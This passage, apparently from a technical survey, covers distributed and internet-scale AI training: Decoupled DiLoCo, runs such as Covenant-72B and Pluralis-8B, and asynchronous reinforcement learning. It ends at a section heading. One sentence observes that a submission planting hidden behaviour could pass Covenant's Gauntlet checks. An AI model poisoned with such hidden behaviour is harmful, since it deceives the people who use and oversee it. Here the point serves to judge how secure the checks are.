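The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 64 copies, but only for the 150-million-parameter model. Douillard and colleagues kept the number of steps per copy constant, so each added copy brought more data and compute. Going from 8 copies to 64 improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. A single copy trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 with an eighth of the compute used by the 64 copies. Part of this inefficiency comes from the general limit on batch size, which would affect ordinary data parallelism too. Still, the result suggests that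 a small model can't make good use of that many copies.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both versions of DiLoCo described so far, all groups have to reach the merge before any can continue for long, so one broken machine can hold up the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, presents a version that removes this dependence.

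The system has several learners and one syncer. A learner is a group of AI chips that trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. The syncer keeps the shared parameters and runs the outer optimizer. This work is light enough for ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. Google splits the work into one part per learner.

Google divided the model into 24 pieces and merged one at each step, so each piece came up every 24 steps. A merge works as follows:

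1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update of each piece. It continues training without waiting for a reply.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
3. If there is time, the syncer waits a little longer for others. This extra wait is the grace window.
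4. It collects the current piece from the learners that reported, combines their changes and applies the outer optimizer.
5. It sends the new piece to the learners, which overwrite their own versions.

The length of the grace window depends on how much time is left before the learners need the merged piece. Google allowed two training steps for each exchange, so

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge).

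The spare time is 12 seconds when each step takes 10 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 3 seconds and merging takes 5 seconds. The syncer can wait for part of this time without causing delays.

Learners can run at different speeds, so the syncer gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps).

A learner that processes twice as many tokens as another gets twice the weight if it also takes twice as many steps. If it takes the same number of steps, it gets four times the weight, because its larger batches give more reliable changes.

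A test with two generations of Google's TPU chips showed how important the grace window is. The eight learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model, and the slowest was 18% slower than the fastest before Google added further random variation.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
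| 1 | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The faster learners were often idle when the syncer waited for all eight. Waiting for only one eliminated the idle time, but the syncer then usually merged a single learner at a time, and the model became much worse. The grace window restored the model's quality without idle time.

A learner that fails can copy the current state from another learner and rejoin later. The same procedure lets an operator add spare chips for part of a run. In one test, Google started with 4 learners and intermittently increased the number to 16, keeping the total compute constant. The run took 62% of its original time, compared with 80% for data parallelism with the same extra chips. The extra chips were available for half of the computing, and 16 learners work four times as fast as 4, so the shortest possible time was 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5% of the original. Changing the number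 of learners therefore added almost no time.

### Simulated failures and a real run

Google's largest numbers come from a simulation in which each chip fails about once a year and the system takes tens of seconds to rearrange itself after a failure. The table shows goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps. An "elastic" system can continue on the remaining chips after a failure, as Google's did when it trained Gemini 2.5.

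| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, not elastic | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| One elastic learner | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 93% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

With 1.2 million chips, a failure would occur every 26 seconds on average. Splitting the chips among eight learners raises goodput from 58% to 88%, because each failure interrupts only an eighth of the system. This is the same goodput as one elastic learner with 150,000 chips. Google's team found that, in general, splitting a system into N learners gives each learner the reliability of a system 1/N the size.

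Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) shows a bigger advantage, 88% against 27%. The 27% matches the figure for the non-elastic system. Google already has an elastic system, so that system's 58% is the better comparison.

The assumed failure rate is also high. One failure per chip per year is one every 8,760 chip-hours, close to the figure Meta reported for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, but Meta's Llama 3.1 run had one interruption every 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 206,000 of the simulated chips. According to the table, eight learners would then improve goodput by between 10 and 16 percentage points rather than 30. They would therefore help at the scale of the newest sites, but would help much more in larger clusters that don't exist yet.

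Google also trained actual models on thousands of chips and imposed the simulated failures on them. When a simulated chip failed, the software dropped the corresponding share of the batch. With eight learners, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, both without failures and with the failure rate of 1.2 million chips. The same model trained with data parallelism scored 70.1 without failures and 69.7 with them. Results were similar for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. These experiments are good evidence that the method can tolerate missing and outdated updates, but they don't test whether the software could coordinate a million chips.

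According to Douillard, Google tested the method over real distances in a separate run, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with 2 to 5 gigabits per second of long-distance bandwidth. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the bandwidth of the 57.6-terabit connection described earlier, and Google says existing internet connections between data centers can provide it. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization.

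A rough calculation shows how sending less data at a time could produce a speedup of that size. With 16-bit numbers and four participants, the ring formula gives 288 gigabits for a full gradient, which would take 58 to 144 seconds to send at every step. Sending one of 24 pieces takes 2.4 to 6 seconds, and the chips can keep training in the meantime.

Google's training run is stronger evidence for training across linked sites than the simulations are, because its delays and bandwidth limits were real. But in its announcement, Google didn't give the number of chips or tokens used. All four regions also belonged to one company with its own software and staff, so the run doesn't show that independent owners could do the same.

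In November 2026, a news aggregator reported that Core Automation had trained a model of about 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, over a 25-gigabit link. Sending a full 16-bit gradient at every step would take about 20 seconds on such a link, while the signal delay would be only 0.07 seconds. If the report is accurate, it would extend the evidence to a larger model and an intercontinental distance, but the reported figures don't show whether the model was as good as one trained at a single site.

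### Larger models and smaller participants

The models in these experiments are very small by frontier standards. Training the 10-billion-parameter model in the scaling study took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and training Google's 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²². Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took roughly 17,000 times as much compute as the larger of these. No experiment has measured whether a 0.3% difference in loss, which may be unimportant at 10 billion parameters, stays that small in a frontier run.

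Experiments with bigger models have been less complete. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a related method called DiLoCoX was used to train a model of 107 billion parameters over links limited by software to 1 gigabit per second. Its developers report that training was 357 times faster than with ordinary synchronization, with negligible harm to learning. But they trained the model only partially, so the result is better evidence of the method's speed than of the quality of a finished model.

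*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes a system for training across scattered and mismatched GPUs and tests it on models of up to 1 billion parameters. It argues that models of 70 billion parameters or more will need new strategies rather than larger versions of the same system. One option is to spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over several sites. But tokens would have to travel between sites to reach their experts, and a poor arrangement could increase traffic and destabilize training.

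Memory is a more immediate obstacle for small participants. DiLoCo divides the data among the groups but not the model, so every group must hold a complete copy. Standard training stores three numbers per parameter: the parameter itself and two that the inner optimizer uses. DiLoCo adds two more for the outer optimizer. At four bytes each, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs

671 billion × 5 × 4 bytes ≈ 13.4 terabytes,

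the memory of about 168 H100 GPUs. The streaming version can keep nearly all of the outer optimizer's numbers in ordinary computer memory, but each group would still need about 100 H100s, plus room for activations.

A company with several data centers can easily provide the hardware each copy needs, but a participant with a single eight-GPU server can't, however rarely the copies merge. To include such participants in training a model of this size, a network would have to split each copy among several owners, for example by running a pipeline between them. The chips would then have to exchange activations throughout every step, which is the constant communication that DiLoCo avoids.

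## Training runs carried out over the public internet

A few groups have trained models outside controlled experiments, on machines with different owners linked by ordinary internet connections. Volunteer projects came first. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one in which a community with consumer hardware finished a run in 22 days that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100 GPUs.

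The table lists the main pretraining runs since 2024. Most of the figures come from the developers' reports, and those for INTELLECT-1 and Consilience come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Compute is calculated as 6 operations per parameter per token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured it. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%. A dash marks a missing figure.

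| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware per participant | Who could join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8 H100s | Approved participants | MMLU 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | Approved participants | MMLU 24.2% |
| Node0, from Pluralis (2025) | 7.5 billion | – | – | – | Volunteers | Public test of pipeline training |
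| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8 B200s | Anyone | MMLU 67.1% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1 A100 | Machines the organizers rented | Stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 1 GPU with at least 24 GB | Anyone, 60 at a time | Training loss 2.41 |
| Teutonic-I (2026) | 8.6 billion | – | – | Participant's choice | Anyone | MMLU 75.3% |

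Covenant-72B used the most compute of the training runs over the public internet with known totals. It used about a seventh as much as Beam's pretraining and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

The early runs succeeded technically but produced weak models. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 participants at a time, including individuals and companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, according to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024). They used DiLoCo, alternating about 38 minutes of training with an 8.3-minute merge. The model scored below Meta's Llama 2 7B on MMLU (32.7% against 41.7%), though Llama 2 had trained on twice as much text. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period with a similar amount of training compute. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, despite using nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

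### How Covenant-72B's participants shared their updates

Covenant AI, a company that was then building training software on a blockchain network called Bittensor, started its run on September 12, 2025. Each participant held a complete copy of the model. As in DiLoCo, it trained for a number of steps (30 in this case, over 20 minutes) and then shared its total change, the pseudo-gradient. A method called SparseLoCo compressed that list before sending it:

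1. It divides each matrix of changes into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 numbers.
2. In each block it keeps the 64 largest changes, which is one number in 64.
3. It rounds each of these to 2 bits.
4. It attaches a 12-bit label giving the number's position in the block, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions.

Each number sent therefore takes 14 bits, compared with 32 bits for every number in the full list:

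compression = 64 × 32 ÷ 14 ≈ 146.

For 72.7 billion parameters, the full list would be 291 gigabytes, and the compressed list is 2 gigabytes. A more efficient code could in theory shorten the position labels to about 7.4 bits each, raising the compression to about 219-fold, but Lidin and colleagues found that it took too much extra processing.

Dropping 63 of every 64 changes would lose a lot of information if the participant simply discarded them. Instead it stores what it leaves out and adds 95% of it to the next round's changes:

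sent = Compress(0.95 × leftover + Δ)

new leftover = 0.95 × leftover + Δ − sent.

A small change that recurs each round builds up until it is large enough to send. Every participant then averages the lists and subtracts the result from the shared parameters, without the momentum that DiLoCo uses.

Participants keep different positions in each block, so they exchanged whole lists instead of adding them up around a ring. Each participant uploaded its list to cloud storage, and the others downloaded it. With 20 participants, each uploads 2 gigabytes and downloads about 38 every round. The download grows with the number of participants, whereas in a ring the traffic per participant hardly changes. With 1,000 participants, each would download about 2 terabytes every round.

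Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. They give the bandwidth limits as 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but these limits are inconsistent with the 70-second average. At those speeds, the upload would take 145 seconds and the download another ten minutes, so the chips would be training only about 62% of the time. The reported time would be roughly right if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, also gives a communication overhead of 6%, so the participants probably had connections of several gigabits per second, which are common in data centers but rare in homes.

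### Who took part, and what it cost them

Participants needed no approval, but Covenant AI advised that only those with at least eight B200 GPUs, or the equivalent, could compete. Eight B200s rented for about $50 an hour in mid-2026, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. The 6,190 rounds, at about 21 minutes each, add up to 91 days, so renting the hardware for the whole run would have cost about $109,000. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* estimates that buying the chips would have cost $240,000 to $320,000.

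On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different participants contributed at some point, but far fewer did so at any one time. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, on a fixed schedule, but Covenant AI held it constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run because low turnout meant that reaching the planned number of tokens would take longer than expected.

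While training, each GPU did roughly 500 trillion useful operations per second, similar to the GPUs in Beam's run. The internet connection therefore slowed each chip only a little, and the run was small because it had few chips. Averaged over 91 days, the whole network did about 6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the network's effective throughput at 9 × 10¹⁷, about 300 times less than that of Microsoft's site near Atlanta. But at that rate the run would have taken six days, so the estimate was probably closer to the chips' peak speed. By the paper's figures, the network was about 5,000 times slower than the Atlanta site, which could do the run's computing in under half an hour.

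### Checking contributions from strangers

Bittensor pays participants in newly created tokens, which gives them a reason to submit worthless or copied work. To catch such submissions, Covenant AI relied on a scoring system called Gauntlet. A validator, the participant that judges the others' submissions, proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It runs quick checks on every submission, for instance that the participant started from the current version of the model.
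2. For some of the participants, it measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying the submission. A larger drop earns a higher score.
3. It compares the drop on text that it had assigned to that participant with the drop on other text.
4. It combines the results with the participant's record from earlier rounds, because a test on a small batch is noisy, and selects the submissions to use.

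The third step defends against copying. If a participant trained on the assigned text, their submission should improve the model more on that text than on other text. A copied submission lacks this advantage, and Gauntlet gives a negative score when the improvement is larger on the other text. The system also rescales submissions by their typical size so that one with very large numbers can't dominate the average.

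About 31% of submissions went unused. Part of that was deliberate, because the system kept a few extra participants active so that one could immediately replace a dropout. Somebody still paid for the unused computing, and a single owner's cluster has no equivalent cost apart from its spare hardware.

The finished model shows that the checks were good enough for training to succeed, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. Gauntlet measures prediction error on samples of text, so a submission that lowered the error while planting hidden behavior might well pass.

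The run also depended on a few central parts. All participants exchanged their lists through one company's storage service, and the leading validator kept the saved copies of the model that participants needed if they joined late. That validator sometimes ran out of memory, which left participants out of sync. The token count is an estimate, because participants sent only their compressed changes. Multiplying rounds, steps, batch size and average participants gives 1.23 trillion tokens, 12% more than the reported total, without correcting for failed uploads.

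### Covenant-72B's benchmark results

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others of similar size trained in ordinary clusters: Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
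| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two, though it was trained with less compute than either. Its lead on MMLU came entirely from the last 14 billion tokens of training, a selection of higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics. Before that stage it scored 62.5%, below both other models.

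The three models differ in their training text and much else, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. The formula from the DiLoCo scaling study predicts that 17 copies need about twice as much compute as one to reach the same loss. A penalty of that size could easily go unnoticed in this comparison, but a tenfold penalty would be much easier to notice, and there is no sign of one. The reference models are old, though, and a model that matched Llama 2 in 2026 was still far behind the best models of the time.

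### Splitting one model among many owners

Splitting a model into stages that run on different owners' machines would let people with smaller machines join, but the activations passing between stages would overwhelm a typical internet connection unless the developers found a way to shrink them.

Pluralis Research, a company that works on internet training, solved this well enough to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model between May 14 and June 23, 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, called Pluralis-8B. The model had seven stages, and contributors could join the middle five while Pluralis ran the first and last itself. For each sequence of text, a coordinating program called a trainer picked one machine at every stage, sent it the activations, and passed the result to the next stage.

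A sequence of 4,096 tokens has 5,120 numbers per token at each stage boundary. At 32 bits per number, that is 671 megabits, which takes 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed for contributors. The typical machine needed only about 0.28 seconds for its computation.

Pluralis reduced the data 100-fold by restricting what the layers could produce. In a language model of this kind, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token. Pluralis confined these additions to about 51 fixed directions in the 5,120-dimensional space, so that 51 coordinates describe them completely. If *U* is the matrix that holds these directions, each layer's output matrix *W* has the form

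*W* = *Z* × *U*ᵀ,

and training adjusts only the much smaller matrix *Z*. For activations *X*, the sender and receiver compute

sent = (*X* − known part) × *U*

rebuilt = sent × *U*ᵀ + known part.

The known part depends only on the tokens in the text and their positions, so the sender and receiver can each compute it. The receiver gets back exactly what the sender had, because the layers can't produce anything outside the 51 directions. This restriction makes the model less flexible. It has 8.6 billion parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

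About 15 machines held copies of each middle stage. Each machine trained its copy independently, and every 20 steps the machines averaged 5% of their parameters, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps, or about every five and a half hours. The machines kept training while they waited for an average. When it arrived, each machine added the difference between the average and its own earlier values to its current values, which preserved what it had learned in the meantime.

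The copies differed slightly between rounds of averaging, so the backward pass for each sequence had to run on the same machines as the forward pass. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, sending the backward pass to other copies raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps.

### Dropouts and limits on participation

Contributors to Pluralis-8B joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run had about 60 places over five weeks, so the average stay was around three days. A new machine downloaded a saved copy of its stage, received averages for 400 steps, and processed text for another 100 before its own updates counted. This took about seven hours, or a tenth of the average stay.

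Training continued despite the turnover of machines. Near step 40,000 a large group left at once, and the loss rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues also deliberately caused failures while training the 1-billion-parameter model. Learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the machines were completing the averaging rounds, and sped up again once the faulty machines had left. In the public run, a machine that failed two out of three rounds shut itself down.

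Per unit of peak computing capacity, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a published benchmark for a model of similar size on a cluster of H100s. Its loss was slightly higher than that of a reference run on a reliable cluster, though the reference run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The reference model had the same restricted layers and sparse averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it doesn't measure any harm from the compression itself.

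The run had more willing contributors than it could use. Of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join, 208 got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. The last stage was the slowest part of the pipeline, but Pluralis chose not to add machines there because more copies of that stage would have drifted further apart. Covenant AI's limit of 20 updates per round also restricted how many contributors it could use. Both networks were open to anyone, but neither had a way to use many more contributors to train at a much larger scale.

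Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. Its machines in the first and last stages had 30% of the total peak capacity, and it ran four more machines in each of the middle stages. If those were as fast as the contributors' machines, contributors supplied about half of the capacity. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, because a contributor who left during the calculation would have disrupted everyone else. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", though they want later versions to work without a central organizer.

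The two networks handled trust differently. Pluralis checked each machine's memory, connection and software before admitting it, and gave it a signed credential that other machines could verify. This keeps out modified software as long as nobody defeats the check. Gauntlet tests each participant's contribution instead, so participants can run any software.

### Orion-100B and the cost of scattered chips

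Orion-100B applied the pipeline approach to a much larger model. Its developer, Macrocosmos, split 100 billion parameters into 16 stages and ran three copies of each stage, using 48 single A100 GPUs in five US data centers. It compressed the activations 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. The machines had a median upload speed of 856 megabits per second. Macrocosmos rented all of them, so the run didn't test open participation. It had tried that in June 2025 with a 15-billion-parameter model, and by Cruz's account the system failed almost immediately under overload and attacks.

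Orion-100B trained on 1.1 billion tokens before Macrocosmos stopped the run to save money. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 2 trillion tokens. The 48 GPUs processed about 9,000 tokens per second, so they would have taken seven years to process that many, even without pauses. The run is good evidence that a pipeline of this size can operate between distant machines, but it provides almost no evidence about how good the finished model would be.

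Cruz reports that the system trained at about 65% of the speed of the same GPUs in one data center. That figure excludes the 22 minutes of merging after every 100 minutes of training. Including the merging lowers it to about 53% of the speed of a cluster that never paused. Merging every 100 steps instead of every 10 would recover most of the difference between the two figures, if it didn't harm the model.

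Cruz also argues that the approach is cheaper, because one copy of the model on 16 A100s costs $20 an hour, while the eight B200s of a Covenant participant cost $50. But the B200s perform far more computation in that hour.

| | One Orion-100B copy | One Covenant-72B participant |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 16 A100s | 8 B200s |
| Price per hour | $20 | $50 |
| Useful operations per second while training | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |
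| Share of time spent training | 82% | 94.5% |
| Useful operations per dollar | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |

Per unit of compute, Orion-100B loses its 2.5-fold advantage and Covenant-72B is slightly ahead. If the compute used for unused submissions is included, Covenant-72B is somewhat behind (2.0 × 10¹⁷). Orion-100B had no such waste because it had no contributions from strangers to check.

If scattered A100s work at 53% of the speed of those in an ordinary cluster, they save money only when they rent for less than 53% of the price. At $1.25 an hour, a scattered A100 is the cheaper option only if a clustered one costs more than about $2.35. Discounts that large may be available on old or idle chips. Macrocosmos plans to use machines that their owners can reclaim at short notice, at discounts of up to 90%, but Orion-100B didn't test whether training would hold up on such machines.

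The design does make the minimum contribution much cheaper. One A100 costs $1.25 an hour, a fortieth of the price of the smallest useful contribution to Covenant-72B.

### A contest instead of a shared run

Teutonic-I, a contest that ran on Bittensor from June 2 to August 10, 2026, avoided the communication problem by not combining participants' gradients. According to *Teutonic-I 10B*, Dendrite Holdings' documentation for the model, participants downloaded the current best model, the "king", trained it further with whatever data and hardware they liked, and submitted the result as a challenger.

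An evaluator ran both models on the same passages of text and calculated how much lower the challenger's loss was on each one. It then resampled these differences 10,000 times to estimate a lower bound for the average improvement. The challenger became king only if that bound was above 0.0015, at a significance level of 0.001. Even without the minimum margin, a test this strict should let only about two challengers win by chance in 2,163 duels. In total, 203 challengers won, and the 191st king was the best model.

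This needs very little bandwidth because each participant sends a 17-gigabyte copy of the model only once per attempt. Participants don't have to stay online, and one who drops out doesn't delay the others. Submitting a copy of the king is pointless because it can't beat the original.

The disadvantage is that the participants' work isn't combined. The 1,960 losing duels, 91% of the total, contributed nothing to the final model. The king also changed every eight hours on average, so anyone who trained for longer risked having to beat a better model than the one they had started from. This favors short training runs over long ones. And because each participant must train the whole model alone, the contest can't produce a model too large for a single participant to train.

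Teutonic-I still scored well, averaging 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. But Dendrite Holdings doesn't name the 12 datasets used in the contest or report a check for overlap between training text and benchmark questions. Participants also kept their methods and hardware private, so the total compute is unknown. The result shows that a contest among independent owners can yield a strong small model, but not that they needed less computing than a single owner would have, and they may have needed much more.

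### Payment and control

The 176 operators who lent machines to Pluralis-8B could see their contribution score and ranking on a public website. Pluralis hopes eventually to give contributors a financial stake. In its design, each participant holds only one stage of the model, so nobody can obtain the complete model, and the contributors could in principle share the income from it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* develops this idea further, with the aim of making the parameters impossible to extract from the network. Covenant AI instead published its model for anyone to use.

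Bittensor's participants receive tokens during a training run, which helps explain how Covenant AI attracted people with $50-an-hour hardware. Paying them this way also makes the run depend on the token's price and on whoever controls its distribution. On April 9, 2026, a month after publishing its paper on the model, Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a supposedly decentralized network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The token fell by 15% before partly recovering.

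Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's projects, restricted its moderation rights and put pressure on it by selling tokens. Steeves denied that he was able to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Whoever is right, the dispute showed that Gauntlet, which can protect a run from dishonest participants, can't protect the developer or the participants from a change in how the network pays them.

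Subnet 3, the part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B, was running the Teutonic contest less than two months after it became empty. Steeves is the first author listed on the technical report for the model that the contest produced.

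## Reinforcement learning runs on loosely connected machines

Pretraining over the internet is difficult mainly because the participants have to keep merging their changes to the model. Reinforcement learning, the stage that usually follows, mostly avoids this. A machine needs only the model's weights to attempt a problem, and it can finish the attempt, called a rollout, without contacting any other machine. A smaller group of chips, the only part of the system that needs a fast network, collects the scored rollouts, updates the model and sends out new weights from time to time.

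The best-known example is INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1. The model's weights took up 62 gigabytes, and each round of training used 4,096 rollouts. Even at 10,000 tokens each and four bytes per token, those rollouts would total only 164 megabytes across all machines. Contributors therefore uploaded far less data than they downloaded.

### One round of training

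A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model learns from several attempts at the same problem. A round works as follows:

1. The training cluster publishes its latest weights, and the generating machines download them.
2. Each machine takes a problem and makes a group of attempts at it, 16 in Prime Intellect's runs.
3. A program scores every attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
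4. The training cluster gathers enough groups for a batch and calculates each attempt's advantage, which shows how it compares with the rest of its group.
5. It changes the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The formula for step 4 is

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

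In synchronous training, the generating machines stop after step 3 and wait for new weights, and a batch isn't complete until its slowest attempt finishes. In asynchronous training, the machines keep generating with the old weights. This keeps the chips busy, but the model learns from text that an older version of it wrote. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) defines policy lag as the age of that version, counted in updates, and policy drift as how far the model's token probabilities have moved since.

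Inside one data center, a lag of one round is enough to keep both groups of chips working. Sending the weights over the internet takes longer, and *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a lag of two rounds. In its main run, sending the weights to all machines took 14 minutes on average, and gathering a batch of checked rollouts took another 29. The 43-minute total is about the length of two 21-minute training rounds, and the training chips were rarely idle.

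Newer systems also replace the weights in the middle of an attempt, a technique from *PipelineRL* (2025). The generating machine pauses, loads the new weights and continues the same text, so one attempt may contain text from several versions of the model. Prime Intellect used this technique for its next model, INTELLECT-3, and each training step took about 25 minutes. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that steps took more than twice as long without it.

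### What outdated rollouts cost

Short lags seem to do little harm. Before INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four rounds, and its rewards rose as they did in a synchronous run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared several limits on lag in a system with mid-attempt updates and found that a limit of eight steps worked best. Epoch AI says a lag of two to five steps is typical.

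Reusing old rollouts for longer lowers accuracy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch of rollouts. After 1,600 total updates, every algorithm tested had lower average accuracy with 16 updates per batch than with 4.

The size of the updates matters as well as their number. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with different learning rates *η* and different numbers of updates *S* between deliveries of new weights. Training stayed stable as long as

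*S* × *η* < a fixed threshold.

Going from 4 to 16 updates between deliveries therefore means cutting the maximum learning rate to about a quarter. Above that maximum, rewards could rise for a long time before suddenly collapsing. This happened when the number of updates times the learning rate reached a roughly fixed total, so halving the learning rate might only double the time before failure. A short test like the one before INTELLECT-2 can't rule out a later collapse. However, Song and colleagues used plain GRPO, while practical systems add corrections for outdated text.

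Most corrections rely on the importance ratio of each token:

ratio = probability under the current model ÷ probability when generated.

A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 15% gets a ratio of 1.5. GRPO typically limits the effect of ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, but for below-average attempts it sets no upper limit, so a single token can cause a huge update. Prime Intellect added a cap of 4 for INTELLECT-2, which made training much more stable. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) attributes collapse at long lags more narrowly to tokens from below-average attempts that already have a low probability under the current model. Old rollouts still contain useful information, so better filters might permit longer lags.

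Some mismatch remains even with no lag. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) explains that generation and training use different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect recalculated the old probabilities on its training cluster, using the weights from the start of the round instead of the older ones that had produced the text. The ratio therefore did not account for the drift from the two-round lag. For INTELLECT-3, the company used the probabilities recorded during generation and ignored any token with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5. Senghaas and colleagues warn that this mismatch can crash a run several days in.

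*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that discarding rollouts past an age limit can also bias training toward easy problems, because hard problems need longer attempts, which are more likely to be out of date when they finish. Logs in *DORA* (2026) link staleness to difficulty in the same way. Up-to-date rollouts were correct 58.9% of the time and those one version old 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. The bias could be worse in a network of mixed hardware, because slow machines take longest over hard problems.

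### INTELLECT-2's contributors

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 285,000 mathematics and coding problems. The company ran the training cluster, and anyone could contribute machines to generate rollouts. According to the launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, were enough. The company planned to give weaker machines problems with lower limits on answer length, so that they would finish at about the same time as faster ones.

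Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes took part. The paper acknowledges only 18 contributors by name, so some of them probably ran many nodes. The central servers that registered machines, assigned work and distributed weights all belonged to Prime Intellect.

The contributors supplied about four times as much compute as the training cluster (the paper gives 4.5 in one place and about 4 in another). The paper describes this as a ratio of FLOP, but it more likely compares the capacity of the two groups of GPUs. By the usual counting rule, generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so a 4.5-fold ratio of FLOP would mean generating 13.5 tokens for every one used in training. The system did discard groups in which all attempts had the same score, but it would have had to discard over 90% of its output to reach that ratio.

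### How Prime Intellect checked the rollouts

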